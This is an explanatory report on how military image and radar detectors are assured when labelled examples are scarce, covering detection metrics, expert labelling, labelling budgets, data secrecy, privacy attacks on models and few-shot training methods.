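# Assuring military machine learning when labelled examples are scarce

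## Rare targets, few labels and what assurance means

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use machine learning, software that works out its rules from examples, to search images, radar data and recordings for things of military interest. Before they rely on this software, somebody has to show that it is fit for the job, which is called assurance. Much of the evidence comes from testing the software on labelled examples, whose correct answers people already know. These examples are scarce for the objects that armed forces most want to find, and developers need the same ones to build the software.

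Suppose an agency wants to find one type of mobile missile launcher in satellite images. Its archive holds millions of images, but an analyst has marked the launcher in 40 of them, and no other confirmed pictures of it exist.

### From the sensor to the decision

A satellite photographs a region, producing an image tens of thousands of pixels wide. Each pixel covers perhaps half a metre, so a launcher 12 metres long is about 24 pixels long in the image. Software cuts the image into small overlapping squares, called chips. A neural network, which is a program with millions of adjustable numbers, takes the pixel values of one chip and outputs a score between 0 and 1. A high score means that the chip resembles the launchers in the training examples. The score can be read as the probability that a launcher is there only if somebody has checked that, for example, nine in ten chips scoring 0.9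 contain one.

The agency then picks a threshold, say 0.9. Chips that score higher go to an analyst. Nobody looks at the rest, so a launcher that scores 0.88 is missed. The analyst opens the full image, checks for wheel tracks and support vehicles, compares older images of the same spot, and accepts or rejects the detection. An officer then decides what follows, which may be another satellite pass, an entry on a map or, in war, a strike. The process keeps people involved by design. *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land sea and air* (2025), a notice from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), presents military AI of this sort as a filter that supports human decisions and does not replace them.

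*Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020) reports a real search of this kind, covering about 90,000 square kilometres of south-east China that contained 16 known missile sites. The researchers trained a network on 101 sites elsewhere in China, ran it on some 19.7 million image chips and kept the 2,079 that scored above 0.9. After merging neighbouring detections, they had 354 candidate sites ranked for human review, including all 16 known sites. A missile site is easier to find than the launcher because it is larger and does not move.

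### Labels, splits and measures

The launcher network is trained by supervised learning. Developers give it chips that a person has labelled "launcher" or "no launcher". A training program compares the network's score for each chip with the label and shifts the network's adjustable numbers slightly to bring the next score closer. After enough rounds the network scores nearly all the training chips correctly, but this proves little about how it will perform on new images. A network with millions of adjustable numbers and only a few dozen launchers to learn from can overfit, which means that it fits accidental details of single images, such as one shadow or one patch of gravel, and may then miss a launcher in a new image.

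Developers detect it by splitting the labelled examples. They might put 24 of the 40 launcher images in a training set, six in a validation set and ten in a test set. They use the validation set to decide when to stop training, which of several networks to keep and where to put the threshold. Those choices favour whatever happened to work on the six validation images, so results on those images look better than they should, and only the ten untouched test images give a fair estimate. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 Dstl guide, compares testing on training data to giving a student the exam paper along with the answers.

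The test set also needs chips without a launcher, which are easy to find because almost all of the archive is empty ground. Suppose the testers add 10,000 of them, and at the 0.9 threshold the detector flags eight of the ten launchers and 20 of the empty chips.

- Recall, the share of real targets that the system finds, is 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- The false alarm rate, the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags, is 20 out of 10,000, or 0.2%.
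- Precision, the share of its detections that are real targets, is 8 out of 28, or about 29%.

A lower threshold would catch more launchers and raise more false alarms, so a recall figure without its false alarm rate means very little.

Precision is the treacherous one of these measures, because it depends on prevalence, the share of all items searched that are real targets. In the test set about one chip in 1,000 shows a launcher. In a real search there might be five in a million. The three measures fit together like this:

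precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

If prevalence falls to 0.000005 while the detector's recall stays at 0.8 and its false alarm rate at 0.002, precision falls from 29% to 0.2%. The analyst receives about 2,004 detections, of which four are launchers. Cannaday and colleagues make the same point, noting that a detector that is right 99% of the time would make some 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres of half-metre imagery. Their own list of 354 candidates included 16 known sites, a precision of about 4.5%.

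All these figures hold only while the images in use resemble the images in the test. If the 40 launchers all stood on dry ground in summer, the first search over snow involves distribution shift, which means that the data in use differ from the data used to train or test the model. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) measured how well detectors perform under such a shift. They ran eight families of detectors, which other developers had trained on civilian pictures, on 3,316 new frames of tanks, other vehicles and people at military sites in France and Norway. The detectors only had to find each object and label it "person" or "vehicle". The best reached an average precision of 29.3%. Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall, and a perfect detector would score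 100%.

Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities raised one detector's score on the aerial frames from 17.5% to 27.1%, but lowered its score on frames taken from the ground from 26.9% to 18.9%. Viewpoint therefore seems to matter as well as the move from civilian to military pictures, though its effect is hard to separate from that of place because all the aerial frames came from France and all the ground frames from Norway. The scoring is also somewhat stricter than an operator's judgement would be. Some detections lost marks because the reference box around a tank included the gun barrel and the detector's box did not.

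### Why defence lacks examples

The simplest reason is that few of the objects exist. *Self-Supervised Pretraining on Satellite Imagery* (2022) describes collecting thousands of examples as impractical for rare objects in satellite images. The number of images can also overstate how many different objects they show. *SAMChat* (2025) trained a small image-and-text model to recognise missile sites, starting from a worldwide list of coordinates compiled by satellite-imagery enthusiasts. The researchers ended up with 318 images, but these showed only 129 different sites. The agency's 40 images could likewise show only 15 launchers, some photographed on several days.

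Opponents also hide their equipment. In April 2026, after five weeks of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN that roughly half of Iran's launchers were still intact by American estimates (*US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*). Iran had kept them in tunnels and caves, and crews moved the mobile ones after firing. Israeli officials put the working share at 20–25%, because they left out launchers that strikes had buried or cut off underground. The two governments disagreed in part about what to count, and whoever labels training data has to settle the same kind of question first. Decoys can also corrupt the labels, because a network trained on dummies labelled as launchers learns to find dummies. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*,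 relaying a New York Times report, describes dummy sites that probably drew strikes and confused the damage counts.

Images are also hard to obtain. Dstl's 2021 guide notes that some data is too expensive to collect and some cannot be collected safely. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, add that militaries restrict access to operational imagery, and that covering the full range of viewpoints, distances and surroundings is expensive or infeasible. Owners seldom share the images they collect. For example, only partners in the European project behind the French and Norwegian frames may use them. Labelling satellite images for defence work often requires military experts. Goupilleau, Ceillier and Corbineau (2021), in *Active learning for object detection in high-resolution satellite images*,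 observe that these experts are rare and spend most of their time on operations.

Governments try to fill the gap. Dstl counts missing target-recognition datasets among the major challenges for defence AI suppliers, and has staged a trial on Salisbury Plain to record military vehicles. In *War Machine Learning*, a University of Turku doctoral dissertation, Vasankari (2026) argues that data is the main constraint on military AI as a whole.

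### Sorting problems by data and labels

Dstl's *Machine Learning with Limited Data*, a December 2020 handbook for practitioners, sorts problems by how much data exists and how much of it is labelled. Different families of methods suit different combinations of the two.

| | Mostly unlabelled | Mostly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| **Small amount of data** | Label it by hand; if there is nothing to label, train from descriptions of the object | Borrow from larger, similar datasets or from expert knowledge; otherwise use older, simpler models |
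| **Large amount of data** | Have people label the most informative part, or use methods that need few labels or none | Ordinary deep learning |

The launcher case fits this scheme awkwardly because it combines a small labelled set, the forty marked images, with a large unlabelled archive. Dstl recognises this combination as typical of defence, where analysts often have a few examples and a large amount of data to search for more.

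For small labelled sets, the handbook first advises collecting and labelling more data, but warns that for many defence problems this is impossible or not worth the cost. At five launchers per million chips, for example, an analyst who labelled 10,000 chips at random would have about a one in 20 chance of finding even one launcher.

The handbook also says that, as a rule of thumb, deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most modern image recognition, need thousands of examples per class. Problems with only tens or hundreds called for special methods, and even older, simpler models typically needed hundreds. That was sound guidance in 2020, but developers can now train with fewer examples by adapting pretrained models, which have already been trained on huge general image collections. Fokkinga and colleagues adapted one to detect 15 types of military vehicle. It reached a mean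 average precision (average precision, averaged over the types) of 62.9 out of 100 with eight real images of each type, and 83.1 with 24. Their pictures came from the web and were mostly close-ups, in which a vehicle is much easier to detect than a launcher 24 pixels long. The old rule also covered only training, and a pretrained network needs as many test images as any other before anyone can state its recall with confidence.

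### Assurance and accuracy

Dstl's 2021 guide defines assurance as providing "a compelling case for the trustworthiness of the system or the algorithm". The case consists of evidence about how the developers worked and how the finished product behaves, set out in a logical structure that a decision maker can follow, but it is not a guarantee. Dstl also wants the people who build the case to look for failures, because it thinks anyone who finds none has probably not looked hard enough.

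Accuracy is a much narrower idea than assurance. It is the share of items that a system classifies correctly, and it is close to useless for rare targets. In the search above, a program that answered "no launcher" to every chip would be 99.9995% accurate but would never find a launcher. Recall and precision avoid this problem, but they too describe only one set of test data. Dstl points out that a good result gives confidence about that data but may reveal little about failures in operation. Assurance also has to cover whether the labels were right, how the system performs in snow or when targets are under camouflage netting, whether the analyst can cope with 2,000 false alarms, and how an opponent might fool the network.

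How much evidence is enough depends on the use. Dstl ties the level of assurance to risk (the likelihood and consequences of failure) and to how widely and how long the system will run. A false alarm wastes some camera time if it only prompts another satellite pass, but it can kill people if it leads to a strike. Evidence that justified the first use could therefore fall far short for the second, even if the detector's recall and precision were identical in both. In 2021 Dstl said that how much assurance is proportionate to a given risk was an unanswered question. The demand for assurance has since become more formal. In *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive to the whole department, the UK Ministry of Defence accepts that it must assure Parliament, the public and its own staff that it adopts AI safely.

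Evidence about recall for the launcher has to come from the same 40 images that the developers want for training, and an image used for training can no longer serve as a fair test. Fokkinga and colleagues could show what eight or 24 training images achieve because they had kept back ten more of each vehicle type for validation and between 21 and 50 for testing. The agency cannot copy that design, since using 24 images for training and ten for validation would leave six for testing. Going from eight training images to 24 improved the vehicle detector by about 20 points. If the agency does the same, the number of images left for validation and testing falls from 32 to 16, which gives it fewer to check whether its own detector improved at all.

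Rotating which examples are held out for testing reduces the loss of training data. Cannaday and colleagues divided their 101 training sites into five parts, trained a network on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every site had been used once for testing. The networks found 99% of the sites, but a different network carried out the search. It was trained on all 101 sites, with 9,504 altered copies of each image instead of 144, and the only known sites left to test it on were the 16 in the search area. An agency that trains on all 40 of its launcher images has none left for testing.

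## How expert labels are made, what they cost and who may see them

The agency's 40 launcher images are examples only because an analyst judged that they showed a launcher. If the analyst was wrong about four of them, the detector will be trained on those mistakes or tested against them, and nobody will be able to tell from its scores which four images are mislabelled.

### From an image to a label

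Labelling starts with a list of categories. The agency has to decide whether the launcher category includes a launcher without its missile, one under a net, a burnt-out one or a dummy. It also has to tell labellers what to do when a picture is too poor to judge. These choices determine what a later recall figure means. A detector might find 90% of all launchers but miss every netted one, and testers could not measure recall on netted launchers if the labellers never recorded netting.

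Organisations need common categories before they can pool examples. If one has 30 images labelled "missile launcher" and another has 40 labelled with the exact model, someone must re-examine all 30 before the two sets can be combined. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for commanders and policymakers, is working with defence and intelligence partners on common standards for these categories.

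Some categories depend on facts that the image doesn't show. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said that distinguishing combatants from non-combatants is "one of the hardest things we do in targeting" (Breaking Defense, *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push*, 2024). A man beside a truck may look the same whether he is a fighter or a driver. A labeller who marks him as a combatant is relying on other intelligence or on a guess, but a model trained on that label is given only the image and the label.

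The labeller then draws a box around each object. Testers usually count a detection as correct only if the detector's box overlaps the labeller's box by enough. They measure this by intersection over union, the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one covers, and commonly require a ratio of 0.5 or more. The same labelling error lowers this ratio more for a small object than for a large one. Suppose the launcher covers 24 by 6 pixels, and the labeller's box extends two pixels too far on every side, making it 28 by 10. A detector that outlines the launcher perfectly then scores 144 ÷ 280, or 0.51, and barely passes. With the same two-pixel error around an object ten times as long and wide, it would score 0.92.

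One analyst's label is seldom enough, and Breaking Defense describes labelling as slow work in which many people review each item. Ideally, a second analyst should label the image without seeing the first analyst's answer, because people tend to accept a box that is already there. In practice, analysts often miss the same launchers, since one under a net is hard for everybody to spot. If each analyst misses 10% of launchers, and half of those are also missed by the other, both miss 5%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 1%.

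When analysts disagree, the project can take a third reading and follow the majority, ask a senior analyst to decide, or look for better evidence, such as a sharper image of the same spot from the next day. Better evidence is preferable where it exists, because two analysts can outvote a third and still be wrong. It also helps to keep each analyst's original answer. Missing a launcher that three analysts disagreed about is a less serious failure than missing one that everybody saw, and testers cannot distinguish the two cases from the final label alone.

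The last step is an audit, in which somebody re-reads a random sample of accepted labels. Some projects also slip images with known answers into each labeller's queue. The launcher labels are easy to audit, since re-reading all 40 might take a morning. Launchers missed among the chips labelled empty are harder to find. At five launchers per million chips, a random sample of 1,000 chips labelled empty would turn up a missed launcher in about one audit in 200, even if the labellers had missed every launcher in the archive.

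### How often experts disagree

Intelligence agencies publish little about disagreement among their own analysts, so the nearest evidence comes from civilian experts. Planetary scientists do a similar job when they search images of the Moon for craters. In *The variability of crater identification among expert and community crater analysts*, Robbins, Antonenko and colleagues (2014) had eight professionals mark craters in the same lunar images. Their counts varied by up to about ±45%, depending on crater size and terrain, and the paper advises particular caution with craters ten pixels across or smaller. The launcher in the running example is six pixels wide and, unlike a crater, may be deliberately hidden.

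An average rate of agreement can hide the cases on which experts disagree most. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared 115 American pathologists with a panel of three specialists. The pathologists matched the panel's diagnosis in 75% of readings overall, but the rate was 96% for invasive cancer and only 48% for atypia, an intermediate condition between harmless and cancerous tissue. If the same pattern holds for military imagery, analysts will agree about a launcher with its missile raised but disagree about one that could be a crane truck, and a detector most needs correct labels for ambiguous cases like the second.

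Agreement is hard to express in one number when the class is rare. Suppose two analysts each mark 20 of 10,000 chips as launchers, with ten in common. They agree on 99.8% of all chips, but that is mostly agreement about empty ground. They agree on a third of the 30 chips that at least one of them marked. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, is 0.50 here, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

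None of this shows which analyst was right. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each labeller's error rates when nobody knows the correct answers. They applied their method to five anaesthetists' judgements of how fit 45 patients were for a general anaesthetic. For launchers, the method would work as follows.

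1. Guess the answer for every image, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true. Count how often each labeller reported a launcher where there was one, and how often where there was none. Also count the share of images with a launcher.
3. Use those rates to work out the probability that each image shows a launcher, so that reliable labellers carry more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting an image with a 70% probability as 0.7 of a launcher, until the numbers settle.

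The calculation in step 3 is Bayes' rule:

probability of a launcher = pA ÷ (pA + (1 − p)B)

Here p is the share of images with a launcher, A is the probability that the labellers would give these answers if a launcher were present, and B is the probability of the same answers if there were none. The method assumes that, given whether a launcher is present, labellers err independently, so A and B are each the product of the individual labellers' probabilities.

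In a hypothetical batch, one image in ten shows a launcher. Analyst 1 reports 95% of real launchers and wrongly reports a launcher in 1% of empty images. Analysts 2 and 3 each report 60% of real launchers and wrongly report a launcher in 10% of empty images. If only Analyst 1 reports a launcher, a majority vote rejects it. The formula gives A = 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 and B = 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081, so the probability of a launcher is 68%. In a batch where only one image in 1,000 shows a launcher, the same answers give a probability of about 2%.

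Few examples weaken the method as well. If an analyst has seen only 20 real launchers, each one moves the estimated miss rate by about five percentage points. The method also depends on the number of analysts. Three analysts answering yes or no can produce eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers. That is just enough to fix seven unknowns (two error rates for each analyst and the share of launchers). Two analysts supply only three numbers for five unknowns, so many different sets of error rates fit equally well. The weakest part is probably the assumption that the analysts' errors are independent. When a good decoy fools all three analysts, the method gives the wrong answer a high probability.

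### How label errors distort a test

Suppose a test set holds 100,000 images, of which 20 show a real target. If the labellers find all 20 but wrongly tag 0.1% of the other images, they add about 100 false targets, bringing the total to about 120. A perfect detector would flag only the 20 real ones, so its recall measured against these labels would be about 17%.

A second reading of the 120 tagged images would remove most of these errors with little work. Finding missed targets would take far more, because somebody would have to reread almost 100,000 images by hand. If the labellers had overlooked five of the 20 targets, a perfect detector would report all 20, but the testers would count five of them as false alarms and calculate a precision of 75%. Rechecking only the detections that disagree with the labels takes less work, but it favours the detector because it leaves out targets that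 both the labellers and the detector missed.

Label errors also distort results when targets make up a large part of the test set. If ten of 100 objects labelled as launchers are really dummies, a perfect detector finds the 90 real launchers and scores 90% recall. Suppose a rival developer's detector, trained on labels with the same mistake, finds 82 of the real launchers and all ten dummies. It scores 92%, so the test ranks it above the perfect detector, although it misses eight real launchers and would send analysts or missiles after dummies. Adding more images labelled in the same way would not help.

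### What the money buys

The best-documented military labelling budget is NGA's. In September 2024 NGA invited bids for Sequoia, a contract of up to seven years and $708 million, mainly to label data for computer vision but also for language processing (NGA 2024). A year later it chose Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company founded in 2020 to label sensitive and classified data. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* gives the term as three years with an option for four more.

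Defense One's *NGA deepens push into AI with country’s largest data-labeling effort* compared the sum with the estimated $800 million spent on data labelling worldwide in 2022. The comparison makes Sequoia look somewhat larger than it is, because the ceiling works out at about $101 million a year, an eighth of the world figure, and NGA need not spend all of it.

NGA's announcement gives no price per label, but a rough calculation shows where the money might go. If a cleared labeller costs $100 an hour, including supervision and a secure office, $101 million pays for about 500 people working full time for a year. Boxing a launcher in an image known to contain one takes minutes, so most of the cost comes from finding the launcher. If there are five launchers per million chips, a labeller searching at random looks through an average of 200,000 chips to find one. At five seconds a chip, that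 takes 278 hours and costs nearly $28,000. Finding forty more launcher images would cost about $1.1 million if each chip were read only once, and many might show vehicles the agency already has images of. Choosing which chips to label, instead of taking them at random, can cut this bill sharply.

Sequoia's main customer is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video and later extended to satellite images. People working on Maven had labelled 150,000 images by hand by December 2017. By 2024 its training data included at least four million labelled images of military objects such as warships. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* also sets out a plan to convert the standardised records that analysts make in their daily work into labels, which would capture expert judgement at little extra cost. But an analyst who records one launcher at a base has not confirmed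 that the rest of the image is empty, so these records would be more reliable as positive examples than as negative ones.

The Ukrainian collections are bigger still. In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence announced a set of more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war. According to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026), the company says the footage has already been validated and labelled for aerial objects, vehicle types and ground activity, and offers it to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. The company did not disclose where the footage came from.

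Half a million hours is 1.8 billion frames even at one frame per second. Labelling them all by hand, at ten seconds each, would take about 2,500 working years. So software probably carried boxes from one frame to the next, or people labelled only selected stretches. Buyers would want to know which, because automatic labelling introduces its own errors. Google warns that the labels generated by a computer vision model for Open Images, its public collection of about nine million pictures, have "a substantial false positive rate".

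Ukraine's government runs a separate platform, Avengers Labs. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes a core of five million annotated frames, mostly from the army's DELTA battle-management system. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s exclusive war data trains AI* reports that the frames come from "tens of thousands" of combat drone flights, an average of roughly 50 to 500 frames per flight. As with the missile-site images, the frames probably show fewer different objects than the total suggests.

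### What the volume leaves out

The ministry lists broad groups: tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones. The air defence group may contain thousands of labelled examples of a common short-range vehicle and hardly any of a scarce long-range radar, and a total for the group would not show this. The totals for Maven and for the Enabled Intelligence footage are also not broken down by type.

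Some gaps follow from where the footage was taken. Ukraine has no jungle, so the sales claim that Peter Kant, Enabled Intelligence's chief executive, made to DefenseScoop, that buyers get "every weather condition, every terrain type", is too broad. Drones over a front line film what an army sends there, so they rarely film missile launchers that stay hundreds of kilometres to the rear, submarines in port or the equipment of a country that is not fighting. Prototypes and newly modified vehicles are missing from any archive until somebody photographs them.

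The viewpoint also differs. A small drone a few hundred metres up can show a vehicle from the side across hundreds of pixels, while the satellite in the running example shows it from above across only 24. Ukrainian footage may help the agency's detector learn general features of military vehicles, but buying it would not add to the 40 confirmed satellite images of this launcher.

### Who may see the labels

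Secrecy shrinks the pool of labellers, because only people with the right clearance can work on classified images, and some programmes also require permission to know about the particular subject. NGA posted its full request for Sequoia bids only on a classified website, so even companies that wanted the work needed access to read the details. A small pool makes a third reading harder to get. Its readers also tend to have trained together and to use the same reference pictures, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes.

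Outside researchers cannot repeat a test on images they are not allowed to see. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports that a system trained on the Avengers data detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The ministry does not describe the test. To measure the detection rate, somebody must list every target in the video, and people watching drone footage miss some. If the list contained 80 of every 100 targets in view and the system found 56 of those 80, its recall on the list would be 70%. Its true recall could be anywhere from 56%, if it found none of the unlisted targets, to 76%, if it found all of them. An independent team could narrow this range by labelling a sample of the video again, but it would need access to the footage.

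Unclassified images offer outsiders a partial substitute. NGA keeps a store of 1.4 million images, largely from commercial satellites, for more than 200 users in government, companies and universities. NGA's *NUDL one pager* says users need a written agreement with the agency and can run their own algorithms on the images. NGA's *NUDL 101* says the platform also has a tool for organising labelling jobs and building labelled training sets. An outside team could use the platform to check whether a training method works in general, but not to check a recall figure for a classified detector, because the platform would hold neither the detector nor the labels behind the figure. Testers with classified access who are outside the development team can check such a figure using withheld test sets.

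Allies face similar limits. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Britain signed an agreement on 24 August 2026 for access to Avengers Labs, the first such access for a foreign partner, and that Ukraine had announced a similar arrangement with Germany in April. Ukraine anonymises the data and releases it after a delay, and British companies work inside a secure perimeter from which they cannot download the dataset, according to *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) describes allies as having "direct access" to more than two million hours of footage through an online portal, which is consistent with these terms if "direct" means working with the footage on Ukraine's platform without taking copies.

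Such terms make assurance harder, because a company that cannot keep the frames depends on the platform's owner whenever it wants to investigate a failure or retest an updated model. This causes delays, during which armies change their camouflage and vehicle fittings. Antoniuk notes that the first technology from the British initiative should go to a defence site in Britain, to protect bases from protesters and from people gathering intelligence. If its developers rely on battlefield frames, they will need separate labelled examples of people at a British fence, since soldiers under drone attack in Ukraine are a poor guide to them.

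The trained model may become secret too. The list of objects it recognises shows what an agency is looking for, and anybody with a copy can test camouflage nets and paint schemes against it until the score drops below the threshold. An agency that trains on classified images may therefore have to treat the model as classified, which keeps it on secure networks and limits who can test it or report its faults. That secrecy is hard to maintain when the model is used on drones. The Ukrainian ministry describes models that guide a drone through the last part of its flight after an operator has picked the target. If such a model runs on board, the enemy gets a copy whenever a drone comes down intact behind its lines.

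### How a model can reveal its training images

Someone who steals a model can recover some information about its training images, even without the image files, because the model's adjustable numbers depend on those images. One technique, membership inference, uses the fact that networks tend to give higher confidence scores to images they were trained on. Suppose the launcher detector scores above 0.99 on all 24 of its training launchers but on only half of other launchers. An opponent has a photograph of one of its own launchers and thinks there is a 50% chance that the agency trained on that image. If the opponent guesses "yes" whenever the score exceeds 0.99 and "no" otherwise, it will be right 75% of the time. When a "yes" is right, the opponent has correctly inferred that a satellite photographed that vehicle at that place and time.

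An attacker can also try to rebuild a training image by starting from random pixels and repeatedly adjusting them to raise the launcher score. If the model was trained on thousands of varied images, the result is usually a blurred mixture that resembles none of them closely, but with very few it may come nearer to a particular image. Models that generate images can reveal more, because they sometimes output near copies of their training images.

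Small training sets raise the risk because each image has more influence. For example, suppose somebody publishes the average of n values between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimal places, and an opponent knows all the values except one. The opponent can multiply the average by n and subtract the known values to get the missing one, apart from the rounding error. With 50 values, that error is at most 0.25, so the opponent learns something about the missing value. With 50,000 values, it could be as large as 250, which is too large to help in guessing a number between 0 and 1. A neural network is far more complicated than an average, but overfitting also raises the risk, since a network that has fitted the gravel in one picture has stored something about that picture.

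### The cost of differential privacy

Rounding happens to protect the larger group, but it guarantees nothing. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, developed a way to add protection by design, now called differential privacy. It applies to procedures that involve some randomness. A procedure has ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single example, and for any set S of possible results,

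P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S)

A small ε means strong protection. With ε = 1, no result can be more than 2.72 times as likely with one version of the example as with the other. An opponent who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a given image was in the training set can raise that estimate to at most 73% by studying the model, whatever method the opponent uses.

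If n values all lie between 0 and 1, changing one of them moves their average by at most 1/n. Adding random noise to the average from a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked bell-like curve) with a scale of 1/(nε) is enough to satisfy the definition of differential privacy. The scale is also the average size of the noise, which with ε = 1 is 0.02 for 50 values and 0.00002 for 50,000.

An error of 0.02 in one average is tolerable, and is usually smaller than the uncertainty from having only 50 values. Training a network is much harder to protect because it draws on the same examples thousands of times, and each time uses up part of the privacy allowance. In the simplest accounting, the ε values of all the uses add up, so if 1,000 averages share a total ε of 1 equally, each gets 0.001.

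| Number of examples | Noise scale for one average | Noise scale for each of 1,000 averages |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 50,000 | 0.00002 | 0.02 |

Noise of 20 makes a value between 0 and 1 useless. Better accounting allows much less noise, but for these averages the set of 50 would still need 1,000 times as much as the set of 50,000.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one example. If one launcher appears in five of the 40 images, a procedure with ε = 1 for each image protects that launcher only at ε = 5, where the permitted ratio is 148. An agency that wants to conceal whether it has ever photographed a particular vehicle or base must group the images by vehicle or base, which leaves fewer units and requires more noise.

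Rare classes create a more basic conflict, because differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the trained model. Suppose the agency has a single picture of a new launcher. If training without it would produce a detector that recognises the new type 10% of the time, training with it under ε = 1 can raise this to at most 27%. The limit loosens quickly with more pictures, but a few dozen do little to average out the noise. The agency may find it more practical to restrict who can hold or query the detector, though each restriction also reduces the number of people who can check its work.

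## Training a recogniser from few labelled examples

The agency has 24 launcher images for training and ten for testing, which is far too few to train a network from scratch. Every practical method therefore takes most of its information from another source, which may be other people's images, the unlabelled part of the archive, further work by the analyst or a written description of the target. Whoever assures the detector has to check that source as well as the 24 labels.

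### Transfer learning

Transfer learning adapts a network pretrained on other images. Its early layers respond to edges and textures, which occur in almost any picture, while the last layers are specific to the original task.

1. Remove the last layer, so that the network turns each image into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. Similar images should get similar lists.
2. Add a small new classifier that turns an embedding into a launcher score.
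3. Train the new classifier on the labelled chips and leave everything else frozen.
4. If the validation results are poor, adjust some or all of the pretrained network too.

The fourth step can raise the score, but it also makes overfitting more likely. Dstl said in its 2020 handbook that developers generally chose how many layers to retrain by "heuristics and guesswork". A common compromise today is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original network and trains a small set of extra numbers inside it. Inkawhich used LoRA at the US Air Force Research Laboratory to adapt a network by training about 1.35 million numbers instead of 87 million (*On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, 2025).

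Those experiments used synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which can image the ground through cloud and in darkness. In a SAR image, a tank is a cluster of bright reflections covered in grainy noise called speckle. It looks nothing like a tank in a photograph, so networks pretrained on web photographs transfer badly to SAR. With ten labelled images for each of 40 types of civilian vehicle, DINOv2, one of the best public networks, reached 14.8% accuracy after fine-tuning with LoRA, compared with 2.5% for random guessing.

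Inkawhich then continued DINOv2's pretraining on about 110,000 unlabelled radar images of ships, land and vehicles, which raised the score to 22.1%. Adding 68,000 unlabelled images from the vehicle dataset's own training set raised it to 51.7%. Without those extra images, the network needed between 50 and 100 labels per type to match that score.

This kind of pretraining is self-supervised, meaning that the training task comes from the images themselves. For example, the network may learn to predict a hidden part of an image. In 2020 Dstl put self-supervised learning at the lowest of nine levels of technological readiness. Most of the best results on radar images now rely on it, and much recent work concerns what the network should predict. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SARATR-X-v2*, argue that predicting raw pixels wastes effort on speckle, which changes from one image of a scene to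 the next. When they had the network predict smoothed outlines and contrasts instead, its accuracy with one labelled image per class rose from 71.7% to 93.4%. They tested it on MSTAR, a set of radar images of military vehicles that the US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) released in the 1990s.

*SAMBA* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) changed which parts of the image to hide, concentrating on the bright reflections. With five labelled examples per class, this raised accuracy from 72.9% to 80.6% on a mixed set of radar targets.

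More pretraining does not always help, however. In *Mine-JEPA*, Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2026) had only 1,170 sonar images of the seabed, the kind navies search for mines. Self-supervised training on these images improved a network with ordinary pretraining, but made DINOv3, a stronger network pretrained on 1.7 billion images, 10 to 13 percentage points worse. Inkawhich had about a hundred times as many radar images, which may be why the same idea worked there.

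### What the pretraining data contained

If self-supervised training includes the test images, the network can adapt to the particular scenes and objects in them, even though the training uses no labels. It will then do better on the test than on new images.

Inkawhich accepts pretraining on the test images when the images to be searched are already in hand and the model doesn't need to work on any others. This applies to an agency searching last year's archive. If the agency wants to search next year's images, it has to keep the test images out of pretraining. The launcher archive contains all 40 marked images, so the agency would have to remove the ten test images before pretraining on it. It should also remove other pictures of the same ten scenes, since the archive may hold dozens of each.

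Published studies differ in whether they keep test images out of pretraining. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XuanJian-DINOSAR*, pretrained a radar model on 367,285 images and state that they kept test images out of both pretraining and model selection. Kwon and colleagues cut their pretraining patches from all 1,170 sonar images, apparently including the tenth they held back for testing.

It is hard to say how much pretraining on test images inflates scores. Inkawhich tested two released versions of SARATR-X, the predecessor of Li and colleagues' model, on MSTAR images taken from a noticeably different angle. The version named "notest" scored 77.3% and the other 82.8%. If the name means that its pretraining left out test images, which seems likely, including them could explain part of the 5.5-point gap, though the versions may differ in other ways.

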